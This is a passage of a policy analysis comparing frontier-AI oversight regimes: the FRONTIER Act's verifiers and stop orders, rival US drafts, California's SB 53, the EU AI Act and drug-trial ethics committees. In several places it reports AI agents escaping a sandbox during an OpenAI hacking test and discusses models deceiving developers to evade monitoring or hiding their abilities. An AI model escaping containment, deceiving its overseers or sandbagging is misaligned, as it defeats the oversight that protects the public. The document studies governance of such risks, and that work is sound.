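A developer must pass both financial tests to enter a higher tier. A startup that spent $20 billion on training and sold nothing would stay in the lowest tier, where it would need no framework, auditor or verifier. A new under secretary for AI security in the Commerce Department could raise the thresholds but not lower them. That is a strange choice, given how quickly fixed computing thresholds go out of date.

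Large developers would have to register each year to develop or release frontier models. This requirement resembles a licence, except that the bill gives officials no grounds for refusing a company that files a truthful statement and pays the fee.

Most violations would carry fines of up to $1 million a day. That would be significant for a company that only just reached the top tier, which would earn about $4.6 million a day, but negligible for Google's parent company, which takes in roughly $1 billion a day.

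### Governance duties without a board committee

No clause requires a safety committee, on the board or elsewhere. A large developer's framework must describe "internal governance practices" that ensure the company follows it. The annual auditor must assess internal controls, including whether the company has appointed senior people to carry out the framework and given them enough power. At the largest companies, the verifier also reviews governance. A company could meet these requirements with a capable executive who reports to the chief executive.

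The under secretary might still require a committee by regulation, since the bill directs that official to set minimum requirements for frameworks, including their governance practices. A developer would probably object that Congress had not authorised something so specific. The Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* calls the rulemaking power "narrow", which would help the developer's case.

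States might have more room to mandate board committees. The bill would stop them from imposing new duties on developers in three areas: disclosure of catastrophic risks, outside audits and verification, and incident reporting. A requirement to have a board committee doesn't seem to fall under any of these. The bill would probably block a state law that made developers get approval before release, including from a state regulator, because the second area includes approvals required as a condition of release.

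The framework must also explain how the developer decides whether to use a model internally. But the developer still chooses its risk thresholds, subject to whatever minimum the under secretary sets. The hypothetical developer could keep its threshold at breaking into ten networks. The annual auditor would check only whether the developer had substantially followed its own rules.

A developer would have 72 hours to report losing control of a model, starting when it learned enough to reasonably believe this had happened. It is unclear when that period would have begun in the Hugging Face case, because different teams at OpenAI saw different warning signs. *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act* (Kelley, 2026) reported that in August Representative Suhas Subramanyam, a Virginia Democrat, wanted to add language to the bill on containing models during tests.

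Employees could report incidents confidentially, but the bill does not protect them from being fired for it. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a critical commentary on the bill, points out that an earlier proposal had strong whistleblower protections and that the sponsors left them out. The omission is serious because verifiers, like committees, depend on staff who are willing to report problems.

### Weighing benefits against catastrophe

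The verifier has to judge whether a developer's precautions are good enough. Under the bill, precautions are good enough if they ensure that a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the likelihood and size of each.

A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in property damage. The model must contribute by helping with a weapon, escaping someone's control, or carrying out, without meaningful human oversight, a cyberattack or an act that would be a serious crime if a person did it.

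A simple calculation shows how the test could work, although the bill does not require verifiers to put a dollar value on everything. Suppose a model would bring $40 billion in benefits, and the worst plausible accident would cost $1 trillion. The model passes if the chance of that accident is 2%, because the expected loss is $20 billion, but fails if the chance is 5%, because the expected loss rises to $50 billion. Nobody can measure the probability of an unprecedented disaster accurately enough to tell 2% from 5%, so two honest verifiers could easily disagree.

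The test also compares total benefits with total risk, so it can excuse a company from taking cheap precautions. Suppose a $100 million safeguard would cut the chance of the accident from 2% to 1%, saving $10 billion in expected losses. The model would pass the test without the safeguard, but an ordinary duty of reasonable care would probably require it.

Congress would set the standard, but private verifiers would do most of the weighing of benefits against risks. The under secretary would apply the same standard when deciding whether a verifier's methods were adequate and whether to revoke its licence. The bill does not provide for anyone to apply the standard before each release. It also does not address how a model's benefits and risks may fall on different people.

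### What a verifier could do

To get a licence, an organisation would have to show that it was independent of the AI industry and submit a plan describing its tests, its staff's qualifications and how it would keep up with new technology. The under secretary would have to find every part of the plan adequate.

Once hired, the verifier would have a right to see unredacted records, examine systems and interview staff. It would therefore have a much better chance than a distant regulator of learning that the test in the hypothetical case was too short. It could also question the limit of ten networks itself, which the annual auditor could not do.

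The verifier would send its report to the company and the under secretary at the same time, so managers could not soften it first. The company would have 14 days to tell the verifier how it planned to respond to any recommendations, and the verifier would then have seven days to give its opinion of those plans. The company would also have to publish a redacted version of the original report.

But the bill does not require the company to follow the recommendations. It fines developers for failing to hire a verifier, withholding information or not responding. A developer could meet the requirement to respond by saying that it intended to change nothing. It could then release the model unless the Commerce secretary stopped it, though it would have to explain itself to the public and perhaps later to a court.

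Six findings would require the under secretary to revoke a verifier's licence. They are that:

- its plan was materially misleading or inaccurate
- it departed from the plan in a way that seriously impaired its work
- a change had compromised its independence
- models it verified failed the benefit-risk standard
- its methods had become obsolete
- it had broken its other duties under the bill

A verifier could avoid the fourth ground by showing that it had identified the problem and recommended an adequate remedy, which the developer failed to carry out. This gives verifiers a reason to report faults, but it may also encourage them to recommend excessive precautions to protect themselves, leaving officials to work out which recommendations matter.

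Verifiers also have a financial reason to be lenient. A developer chooses its verifier and presumably pays it. Representative Scott Franklin, a cosponsor, says the bill focuses on only a "handful" of companies, so a verifier that lost one client might lose a large share of its income. The bill leaves most rules on conflicts of interest to the under secretary, but it directs Congress's auditors, the Government Accountability Office, to report every year on whether verifiers are independent. The under secretary may also hesitate to close a verifier if only two or three are licensed.

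Victims of a catastrophe could sue a verifier only for death or serious injury caused by wilful misconduct, not carelessness, and would have to prove the misconduct by clear and convincing evidence. Few organisations would accept the work if one mistake could bankrupt them, which is a reason to limit their liability. But near-total immunity would remove the legal pressure that company accountants face, so the threat of losing a licence would matter more.

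Verification would also start slowly. The under secretary would have 180 days to write the rules. Once the first suitable verifier got a licence, the largest developers would have a year to comply. If no verifier qualified, the duty would never begin. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*, another critique, notes that the under secretary's position rests on a single line among the definitions. The bill authorises no money for the job, and the registration fees may cover only the cost of registration.

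### Trahan's November revisions

In November 2026, Trahan proposed changing this system by having the government assign verifiers to developers and by adding corrective orders that would require developers to fix problems.

There is good evidence that assigning inspectors to companies can make the inspectors more honest. Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone and colleagues (2013) ran an experiment with 473 industrial plants in the Indian state of Gujarat, where companies normally chose and paid the auditors who measured their pollution. For some plants, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and had others recheck some of their readings. These auditors were 80% less likely to falsely report that a plant had met the pollution standard, and the plants cut their pollution.

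The experiment changed several things at once, so it does not show how much assignment would achieve alone. Pollution is also much easier to remeasure than the risk of a catastrophe. Still, the result suggests that changing who chooses and pays an inspector matters more than general rules about independence. Assignment would also let the government match a developer to a verifier with the right skills, but officials could abuse that power to punish a company they disliked.

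Corrective orders would give the government an option between a recommendation that a developer can ignore and an order that stops its model. In the hypothetical case, the government could make the developer rerun the test with more time for each attempt, without having to show that a disaster was close. Adding this power would make the bill more like ordinary safety regulation and probably harder to pass.

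### How a stop order would work

The Commerce secretary could suspend or restrict a model's development, release or internal use after finding an "imminent catastrophic risk". The power covers all three tiers, so it would apply to the well-funded startup that the other rules don't cover. It would take effect as soon as the bill became law, long before any verifier started work.

A stop order would usually begin with a provisional order. The secretary would need only a preliminary determination of danger and would normally have to give the developer notice and a chance to fix the problem. In an urgent case, the secretary could act first and explain in writing why there was no time for notice.

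The developer would have ten days to request a hearing inside the Commerce Department, where the secretary would have to show that adequate evidence supported the order. A decision would be due within 30 days. If both sides used all their time, the decision would come on day 40, leaving the secretary five days to issue a final order before the provisional one lapsed on day 45. The final order would require a written finding, last 90 days and be renewable on fresh evidence.

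Until a final order was issued, courts could review a provisional order only on constitutional grounds. The developer could then go to a federal court in Washington, where a judge could overturn the order if it was unlawful or arbitrary, but not just because they disagreed about the risk. Disobeying an order would cost up to $10 million a day, and people who wilfully broke one could go to prison for up to ten years.

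The bill's "imminent" requirement may be easier to meet than it sounds. The bill defines an imminent catastrophic risk as a "present or impending" one, so on a literal reading only the risk has to be close, not the harm. A model that could foreseeably help kill 51 people next year would therefore present an imminent risk today. A court might well require the harm itself to be close, since the section is about emergencies. The hypothetical developer's disputed score of nine would be weak evidence under that stricter reading.

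Verifiers would have to alert the secretary within 72 hours if they found that a developer's precautions failed the benefit-risk standard in a way that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. Oddly, this means a verifier would not have to refer a model it considered very dangerous but even more beneficial. The secretary could still act without a referral, or do nothing after receiving one.

The bill would also make this procedure the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. A developer could sue if officials tried another route. This provision responds to the suspension of Anthropic's Fable 5 in June. But it applies only when officials give imminent catastrophic risk as their reason, so they could still use export controls against a model by citing spying or a smaller danger.

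### Who could stop a model under the rival proposals

Several other proposals would give the government a similar power but require it to show different things to use it. A rival House bill, unveiled on the day Obernolte introduced his, would authorise officials to shut down or restrict risky models (Baeza Garcia, 2026, *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack*). The clearest comparison is with two drafts, one from the Senate and one that Anthropic gave to members of Congress.

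| Proposal | Who could stop a model | What they would have to show | When a court would be involved |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | The Commerce secretary | An imminent catastrophic risk | After a final order, if the developer sues |
| Senate draft | The federal government, with exact powers still under negotiation in September | That the model is unsafe, by a standard not yet settled | If the developer challenges the decision |
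| Anthropic's draft | A federal judge in Washington | An imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people | Before the model stops |

Three senators led the Senate talks: Majority Leader John Thune, Commerce Committee Chairman Ted Cruz, and Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat. *US Senate negotiators consider requiring AI firms to mitigate known major risks* (Rozen, 2026) describes a duty of care requiring developers to design models with the goal of preventing catastrophes. The Commerce secretary could demand proof that developers were taking reasonable steps and send government auditors to test their products, according to *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (Rozen, 2026).

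This is potentially stricter than the FRONTIER Act, because "reasonable" could include inexpensive precautions that the Act's benefit-risk test would not require. The auditors would also work for the government. But "reasonable" could mean many things until officials or courts defined it, and the negotiators had not published a text.

Stan (2026) reported in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* that the main dispute was over who would run the safety tests. Klobuchar wanted developers to work with government experts. Maria Cantwell, the Commerce Committee's senior Democrat, said that meaningful legislation would need scientists at the national laboratories to test the most powerful models. Thune argued that Congress could guard against the gravest threats without weakening the country in the AI race. In *Disagreements reemerge in bipartisan AI safety talks*, Gold (2026)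 still considered the Senate bill the most likely to move that year. Trump suggested he would not sign such a bill, saying that existing powers were adequate.

Anthropic's draft bill became public in October, when Politico obtained it. It uses almost the same measure of catastrophe as the FRONTIER Act, but the government would have to persuade a judge before stopping a model, according to The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?* (2026). Under the FRONTIER Act, the government could stop the model before the company had a chance to contest the decision. This difference could decide the outcome when the evidence is uncertain, such as when a test is disputed.

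The draft's controls on evaluators are also weaker. Evaluators would register with the Commerce Department rather than get a licence, so officials would not have to approve their methods first. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), developers could pay evaluators as long as the payment did not depend on the results, and evaluators would have 72 hours to report an imminent danger.

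Safety advocates reacted angrily. In *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, Hashim (2026) writes that the draft is much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and would arguably make it harder than it already is to stop a dangerous model. That is plausible, since the Commerce Department needed no judge's permission in June. Hashim also warns that passing a weak bill now could prevent a stronger one later.

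Anthropic defended the draft as a set of "sensible policies" that it had been advocating since June. A reasonable argument for involving a judge is that a judge could make officials justify decisions like their uneven treatment of Mythos and GPT-5.5. But Anthropic was the target of the June suspension, so it has an interest in making the next one harder. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, reports that the company agreed to rewrite the part that would override state laws after conceding that the wording was not precise enough.

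Obernolte argues that his bill concentrates on the largest developers and gives them "clear rules of the road". The bill also describes in far more detail than its rivals how a stop order would begin and end. A regulator could still use that procedure unfairly, but outsiders could judge its conduct by the published orders.

### The idea of regulatory markets

The FRONTIER Act's licensed verifiers resemble the private regulators that the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield and Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark propose in *Regulatory Markets* (2023). They argue that governments lack the skill and speed to write detailed rules for AI, while industry self-regulation lacks democratic legitimacy. They want governments to set the required outcomes and license private regulators to achieve them. Companies would have to hire a private regulator but could choose which one. Competition would reward regulators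 that found cheaper or better methods, and the government would revoke the licence of any that failed to deliver the outcomes.

The bill follows much of this plan. Applicants would propose their own testing methods, developers would choose among licensed verifiers, and the government would judge verifiers partly by how safe their clients' models were. The main difference is that the verifiers could only make recommendations, while Hadfield and Clark's private regulators would set requirements that their clients had to meet. Trahan's revisions would remove most of the developer's choice, and therefore most of the competition among verifiers.

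That drawback may be worth accepting, because the market works only if the government can tell good regulators from bad ones. With self-driving cars, it could compare crash counts, but it has no such record for AI catastrophes that have not happened. A verifier that missed a grave danger might look as good as a careful one for years and cost less, which would give developers a strong reason to choose it. Licensing officials could look for warning signs, such as loss-of-control incidents that a verifier failed to predict, but they would need considerable expertise to interpret them, so the plan reduces the government's need for experts without removing it.

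### When private judgment becomes public power

American constitutional law limits how far Congress can let private bodies exercise government power. The leading case is *Carter v. Carter Coal Co.* (1936). Congress had let the producers of two-thirds of the nation's coal and representatives of more than half the miners jointly set maximum working hours that bound the rest of the industry. The Supreme Court called this "legislative delegation in its most obnoxious form" because it gave some companies power over others whose interests might conflict with theirs.

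Four years later the Court upheld a revised coal law in *Sunshine Anthracite Coal Co. v. Adkins*. Under that law, boards of producers could propose minimum prices, which a federal commission could approve, reject or change. Private bodies may therefore help the government if they work under its authority.

The Court applied that principle again in *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025). The Federal Communications Commission makes telephone companies pay into a fund that subsidises services in poor and rural areas. A private company forecasts how much the fund will need, and the commission uses the forecast to set the charge. The Court upheld this arrangement by six votes to three because the company advises the commission, which makes the final decision. The commission need not redo the company's work, and the projections stand if it takes no action within 14 days.

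The law on enforcement is less settled. Congress gave a private authority power to regulate horse racing under the Federal Trade Commission's supervision. In 2024 a federal appeals court in New Orleans held that the authority had been given too much power, because it could investigate, fine and sue people without the commission's approval. Other appeals courts disagreed. In 2025 the Supreme Court told the lower courts to reconsider in light of its decision on the telephone fund.

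The FRONTIER Act would probably survive such a challenge. Its verifiers would be independent of the companies they assess, so they would not be regulating competitors. The government would license them, and they could demand information but not fine a developer. Only the Commerce secretary could issue a stop order. Trahan's corrective orders should also survive if a public official decides on them. A law that automatically banned any model that failed a verifier's assessment would be more vulnerable, especially if the developer could not appeal to the government.

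Even if the delegation were constitutional, the democratic objection to it would remain. An under secretary with no budget might approve every corrective order that a verifier suggested, so the private body would in effect make decisions that formally belong to the official.

*Carter* is no obstacle to a statute that requires a company to have a committee with the power to hold back its models. A company can already decide not to release a product, and its board can already give that decision to a few directors. The statute changes how the company decides, but the committee's refusal binds nobody else. By contrast, a verifier whose refusal had legal force would override the company's own choice, which normally only the government can do.

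The difference is smaller when a committee gives its approval. Approval exposes outsiders to a risk they did not choose, so Bamberger's objection to private discretion applies even where the constitutional rule does not. The problem would be much worse if the law treated approval as permission, or as a defence when victims sued, because the committee would then be deciding what other people could do about the danger. The same would be true of a verifier whose approval had that effect. The FRONTIER Act avoids this because it protects verifiers from most lawsuits but gives developers no such protection. A law on safety committees could do the same by making a committee's refusal binding on the company and giving its approval no legal effect.

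## California and the European Union: duties on internal governance without prior approval

Laws in force in California and the European Union regulate how a developer decides whether to release a model, but leave the decision to the developer. No California official can reject a developer's safety rules as too weak, whereas the European Commission can find them inadequate. Since August 2026, the Commission has also had the power to take a model off the market.

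### From SB 1047 to SB 53

State senator Scott Wiener wrote both of California's frontier AI bills. The first, SB 1047, passed the legislature in 2024. It would have banned the release of a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, such as mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage from a cyberattack. Developers would have judged the risk themselves, but a court could later have found that they judged wrongly. They would also have had to give the attorney general their safety plans and be able to turn off models they controlled, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024).

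An early version of California's SB 1047 would have created a Frontier Model Division to enforce its rules. Legislators replaced the division with a Board of Frontier Models, according to Engadget's *California Gov. Newsom vetoes bill SB 1047*. The board would have updated the definition of a covered model and overseen the rules for auditors, but it could not have approved or blocked a release.

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill that September. In his *SB 1047 Veto Message* (2024), he argued that a law aimed only at the largest models could give the public a false sense of security, since smaller ones might be just as dangerous. He also objected that the bill ignored whether a system was used in a high-risk setting, and that it lacked an empirical basis. But he said the state should not wait for a catastrophe before acting, and accepted that it might have to act alone.

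Most of Newsom's reasons for vetoing SB 1047 do not explain why he signed SB 53 a year later. SB 53 has the same computing threshold, reserves its main duties for companies with high revenue, and takes no more account of where a system is used. His demand for evidence explains the decision better. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), written by a group of experts he convened, recommended a "trust but verify" approach, and SB 53 mostly requires companies to disclose information.

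| | SB 1047 (vetoed in 2024) | SB 53 (in force since January 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Who has the main duties | Developers of models that took over 10^26 operations and $100 million to train | Developers of models over 10^26 operations, if annual revenue exceeds $500 million |
| Standard for release | No unreasonable risk of critical harm | The developer's own published framework |
| Outside audit | Every year from 2026 | None |
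| Maximum penalty | 10% of the cost of the computing used in training; 30% for repeat violations | $1 million per violation |

An earlier text of SB 53 in CalMatters' *SB 53* (2025) would also have required large developers to hire an independent auditor every year from 2030. The auditor would have assessed whether the company had substantially complied with its own safety protocol and sent the attorney general a summary. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025) lists the audit among the provisions that legislators dropped to address opponents' concerns. Legislators also cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million.

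Winshell (2025), in *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line*, attributes the weakening to lobbying by the technology industry, and the committee's explanation supports that, although Anthropic backed the bill. The audit would have shown whether companies followed their own rules, though it would not have made those rules stricter. Without it, the state relies on company documents, whistleblowers and outside groups that read the documents closely.

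### What SB 53 requires inside a company

California's *SB 53* (2025) requires a large developer to write, publish and follow a safety framework covering ten subjects. These include how it sets capability thresholds and how it reviews test results before releasing a model or using it extensively inside the company. The framework must also describe "internal governance practices" that ensure staff carry out the rest of it. The statute does not require a board committee, an internal auditor or a named executive. A framework that left every release decision to the chief executive would probably comply, provided the company disclosed that arrangement.

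SB 53 gives directors a new source of information. Every large developer must provide an anonymous channel for employees who manage the risk of serious incidents to report a specific and substantial danger to the public, or a breach of the law. At least once a quarter, the company must share these reports and its responses with its officers and directors, except any accused in a report.

The engineer in the hypothetical case might use this channel, but doubts about a test's time limit may not amount to a specific and substantial danger. A quarterly report could also reach the directors after the model's launch. If the company dismissed the engineer and a court found that a protected report had contributed to the dismissal, the company would have to prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed the engineer anyway. The final amendments removed this protection for contractors.

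SB 53 also requires large developers to send the state's Office of Emergency Services confidential summaries of any assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models, normally every three months. But it gives no official the power to test a model or hold back a release. Only the attorney general can seek penalties. The maximum is $1 million, which the smallest company subject to penalties earns in about 18 hours.

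Developers have 15 days to report a critical safety incident, but most kinds of incident count only if they cause death, injury or catastrophic harm. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* concludes that OpenAI therefore had no duty to report the Hugging Face attack. No injury is required when a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. The law excludes tests designed to provoke such deception. OpenAI was testing hacking ability, so the exclusion might not have applied, but someone would still have had to show that the agents deceived the company.

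Wiener has called the gap a mistake, according to *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026). In August, OpenAI asked California to strengthen the law, according to *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026). Constantin describes OpenAI as a former opponent of SB 53, but Brookings' *What is California’s AI safety law?* lists OpenAI among the companies that had not opposed the law.

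*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026) defends SB 53 as a first step. It argues that because acting too early could entrench bad policy and developers hold much of the expertise, the state should gather evidence now and use it to write better rules later. This approach depends on the evidence reaching the state, but the law apparently did not require a report of the Hugging Face attack. The paper accepts that California needs fuller incident reports and more capacity to evaluate models. Contributors to the report have since moved to Anthropic, OpenAI and the state office that receives incident reports, which suggests that the pool of experts is small.

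Two other states have followed California. New York gives developers 72 hours to report an incident and can fine repeat offenders up to $3 million, a tenth of the maximum in the bill its legislature first passed. Illinois has also enacted a law based on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). The FRONTIER Act would override much of what all three states require.

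### The GPT-5.3-Codex allegation

The first public test of SB 53 came within six weeks of the law taking effect. In early February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model and the first of its models that it rated "high" for cybersecurity risk. The Midas Project, a nonprofit that monitors AI companies, accused OpenAI of breaking its own safety framework. It read the framework as requiring a model with a "high" rating to have safeguards against the model itself misbehaving, for example by deceiving people or hiding its abilities. OpenAI did not appear to have put those safeguards in place.

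Nolan (2026) reported in *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* that OpenAI said the Midas Project had misread the framework, though it conceded that the wording was "ambiguous". The company said the extra safeguards applied only if a model also had long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for extended periods. It had explained this in the safety report released with the model. Its tests suggested that GPT-5.3-Codex lacked this ability, and its Safety Advisory Group, an internal body separate from the board's committee, agreed.

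This defence has two weaknesses. First, OpenAI admitted that it had no definitive test of long-range autonomy and relied on substitutes, while the Midas Project pointed out that an earlier, less capable OpenAI model had already led public rankings for completing tasks alone. Second, OpenAI resolved the ambiguity in its own favour when it released the model. Nathan Calvin of Encode, one of the groups that sponsored SB 53, considered the wording unambiguous.

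SB 53 excuses misleading statements that a company makes reasonably and in good faith, but it has no such exception for failing to follow a framework. A company that honestly misread its framework could therefore still be in violation, although the penalty might be smaller. A judge would have to decide what OpenAI's rule meant when the company released the model.

No judge has done so. The California Attorney General's Office told Nolan that it could neither confirm nor deny an investigation, and no public finding or penalty seems to have followed by early December. The office later accused OpenAI of breaking its own policies, which is close to what SB 53 forbids, but the caption of its complaint cites older, more general laws.

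The Midas Project made a second set of allegations in September. In May, OpenAI had published a separate Frontier Governance Framework and promised to place each new model in one of three risk tiers for each of four dangers: cyber offence, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation and loss of control. Nolan and Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*, found no such tiers in the safety reports for three later releases, including GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI said it was confident that it complied, and described its older framework, which has no category for loss of control, as the foundation of its approach.

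This accusation is easier to check because it doesn't depend on a disputed measure of autonomy. OpenAI may have assigned the tiers privately, but SB 53 also requires developers to publish a summary of their framework assessments and the results by the time of release. If each release counted as one violation, the three releases would cost OpenAI at most $3 million. Tyler Johnston, who founded the Midas Project, told Fortune that companies can choose whatever rules they like and need only follow them.

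### The EU's duties for the most capable models

OpenAI's four categories match the four that the EU's Code of Practice singles out. OpenAI seems to have written one document for both places, so California may be able to enforce promises that the company made with European rules in mind.

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, has its strictest rules for general-purpose models with "systemic risk". It presumes a model is in this group if training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's threshold. The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching that level or learning that it will. It must then test the model, including by attacking it, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, and protect the model from theft.

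These duties have applied since August 2, 2025, though developers of models already on the market then have until August 2027 to comply. The duties do not depend on what a company has promised, so a developer that fully follows a weak framework can still break the Act if it has not adequately reduced the risks.

The Code of Practice explains how to meet the duties. Independent experts drafted it, and the Commission published it in July 2025. Signing is voluntary, but a company that does not sign must show by other means that it complies. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the whole Code, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta declined to sign.

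The Code divides responsibility for systemic risk inside a company into four parts, which closely follow the three lines of defence that Schuett recommends.

| Responsibility | Who should hold it | Place in the three-lines model |
|---|---|---|
| Oversight | A board committee, such as a risk or audit committee, or another suitable independent body | The board |
| Managing the risks | Executives who run research or product development | First line |
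| Support and monitoring | An executive such as a chief risk officer, who does not also run the risky business | Second line |
| Assurance | A head of internal audit or equivalent, with outside help where appropriate | Third line |

A signatory that adopts all four arrangements, as appropriate to its risks, counts as having met this part of the Code. It can also choose another structure and defend it, so a board committee is expected but not compulsory. The signatory must also give the people responsible enough staff, money, computing power and information, which OpenAI's committee appears to lack.

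A signatory may go ahead with a model only if it judges the systemic risks acceptable, but the Code lets the company set its own criteria for acceptable risk and decide who makes that judgment. The Code does not give the committee a veto, and the committee could oversee the process without voting on a release.

### What the AI Office can do

Signatories send a report on each model to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, normally by the time of release, but they do not have to wait for a reply. If the hypothetical developer released its model in Europe with a score of nine, the office could act in stages.

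The AI Office would probably begin by demanding documents, such as the test logs. If these were not enough, it could evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, with access through a programming interface or even to the source code. A scientific panel of outside experts can also prompt an evaluation by alerting the office to a danger. Under the Code, tests should be rigorous enough to bring out a model's full abilities, so a time limit that hid some of them would itself be a fault.

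The Commission could then tell the developer to comply with the Act. It could require stronger safeguards if the evaluation raised a serious and substantiated concern about systemic risk. It could also restrict the model's availability or have the developer withdraw or recall it. A developer that refused would face a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a developer with revenue of $20 billion, that is up to $600 million, or 600 times California's maximum for one violation.

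The result resembles the American stop orders, with the advantage that officials receive a detailed report before they need to act. But, as under the Romney bill, they could act too late to stop a developer from publishing a model's weights.

The Commission's powers to enforce these duties began on August 2, 2026, about three weeks after the Hugging Face attack. There is no public sign that it has restricted or recalled a frontier model since, but four months is a short time for a new regulator, so this is little evidence of whether the powers work. It is also unclear how far the Act would have applied to the attack, because it exempts research and testing before a model reaches the market, and OpenAI did not plan to release the main model involved. But the Code covers more incidents than SB 53 does. Signatories should report a serious cybersecurity breach involving a covered model within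 five days, even if no one is injured.

### Self-assessment and outside bodies

The AI Act has separate rules for high-risk systems, which it defines mainly by their use. Software that sorts job applicants, marks exams or assesses people's credit counts as high-risk, whether or not it runs on a frontier model. These systems need a formal assessment before they go on the market, but for most of them the company that makes the system carries out the assessment itself.

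The maker checks its quality controls, technical documents and design process against the Act's requirements, signs a declaration that the system conforms, and normally registers the system in an EU database. The alternative is assessment by a notified body, an organisation that a national authority has designated to certify products. Many notified bodies are private companies paid by their clients, so even on this stricter route a regulator does not usually make the decision.

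The Act lists eight areas of high-risk use, and makers in seven of them assess their own systems. In the remaining area, biometrics (which includes facial recognition), a maker can choose self-assessment only if it has fully applied official technical standards. Otherwise, a notified body must assess the system. AI in products that already require outside certification, such as many medical devices, goes through the existing procedure for that product.

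EU legislators explained in the Act's preamble that they limited the role of professional certifiers, "at least in an initial phase", because certifiers had experience with product safety but little with the different risks of AI. The Commission can later extend outside assessment to the other seven areas, after considering how well self-assessment has worked and whether notified bodies have enough capacity. In November 2025 the Commission proposed delaying the high-risk rules for the listed uses until as late as December 2027, so evidence on how well self-assessment works may take years to arrive.

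The argument from expertise is reasonable, but it can perpetuate itself, because certifiers gain experience by certifying and have little reason to hire AI specialists while the law requires almost no certification from them. Still, a maker assessing its own hiring software has to apply requirements that the EU wrote, whereas a developer in California checks its frontier model against its own rules.

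### Whether a company's own rules can bind it

Suppose the hypothetical developer reruns its test in California and the model now breaks into eleven networks, one more than its framework allows. If managers release it under the existing limit, they violate SB 53. They can instead raise the limit to twelve and release the model the next day, as long as they publish the new framework within 30 days with a justification, which the law does not require to be sound.

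That still constrains the company somewhat. Managers have to change the rule before the release, not after they are caught breaking it, and they cannot lie about what they did. They also have to publish a summary of the test results by the time of release, so outsiders could compare the eleven with the old limit unless the company redacted the figure on security grounds. These duties would deter a company that cared about its reputation or expected employees to object.

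These duties have not stopped companies from weakening their promises. According to a Future of Life Institute index cited by KQED, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or abandoned commitments to pause development. SB 53 was already in force when Anthropic dropped its unilateral commitments, but it could not make the company keep them.

The duty may also encourage vague frameworks, because a company's lawyers could reasonably conclude that it is safest to commit to very little. A limit of ten networks is easier to enforce against the company that wrote it than a promise to apply "appropriate safeguards". In the GPT-5.3-Codex dispute, OpenAI's main defence relied on ambiguity in its framework.

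California could reduce both problems without adopting prior approval. It could make a company announce a weaker rule 30 days before relying on it, instead of up to 30 days afterwards. It could also require the board's safety committee to approve any such change, which would give part-time directors a clear question to decide and a chance to ask why managers wanted it.

In the EU, signatories must send the AI Office any change to their framework within five business days, with an explanation. More importantly, a company that rewrites its framework must still assess and reduce systemic risk under the Act. The office could decide that a limit of twelve networks is too high, even if the framework allows it. Until it does so, developers will set their own limits in Europe too.

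## Medicines: ethics committees and a regulator judging the same product

US drug law requires both committee review and regulatory approval. A company can't test a new drug on people until an ethics committee approves the trial, and it can't sell the drug until the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approves it. Both requirements have been in force for decades, much longer than any AI law.

Congress first required ethics committees in 1974, two years after the press revealed the Tuskegee study, in which the US Public Health Service left Black men with syphilis untreated for decades to observe the disease. The 1974 law covered research with federal health funding, but FDA rules also require the committees for drug trials that companies pay for themselves.

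### From first trial to sale

Suppose a company has a new heart drug that has passed animal tests. It sends the FDA the results and a plan for the first trial. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *General requirements for use of an investigational new drug* (2011), the company may start the trial 30 days later unless the agency objects, so it doesn't need the FDA's explicit approval at this stage.

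The FDA objects by imposing a clinical hold, an order that delays a planned trial or suspends an ongoing one. The FDA's *IND Application Procedures* lists the grounds, which include an unreasonable risk to participants, unqualified investigators and too little information to judge the risk. The agency can also put a later-phase trial on hold if its design clearly cannot meet its objectives. It can impose a hold by telephone, but it must explain the hold in writing within 30 days.

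The company also needs approval from an institutional review board, a legally required ethics committee. A board has at least five members, including one whose main concerns are not scientific and one with no ties to the institution. It usually belongs to a university, a hospital or a company that sells reviews, not to the drug company. The eCFR's *IRB Functions and Operations* requires the board to find that the trial keeps risks to participants low, that those risks are reasonable given the likely benefits and knowledge, and that participants will give informed consent. The board reviews the trial at least once a year and can suspend it.

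The institution's officials may stop a trial that the board approved, but they may not approve one that it refused. The board's approval doesn't bind the FDA either. A law on AI safety committees could copy the rule for officials almost word for word.

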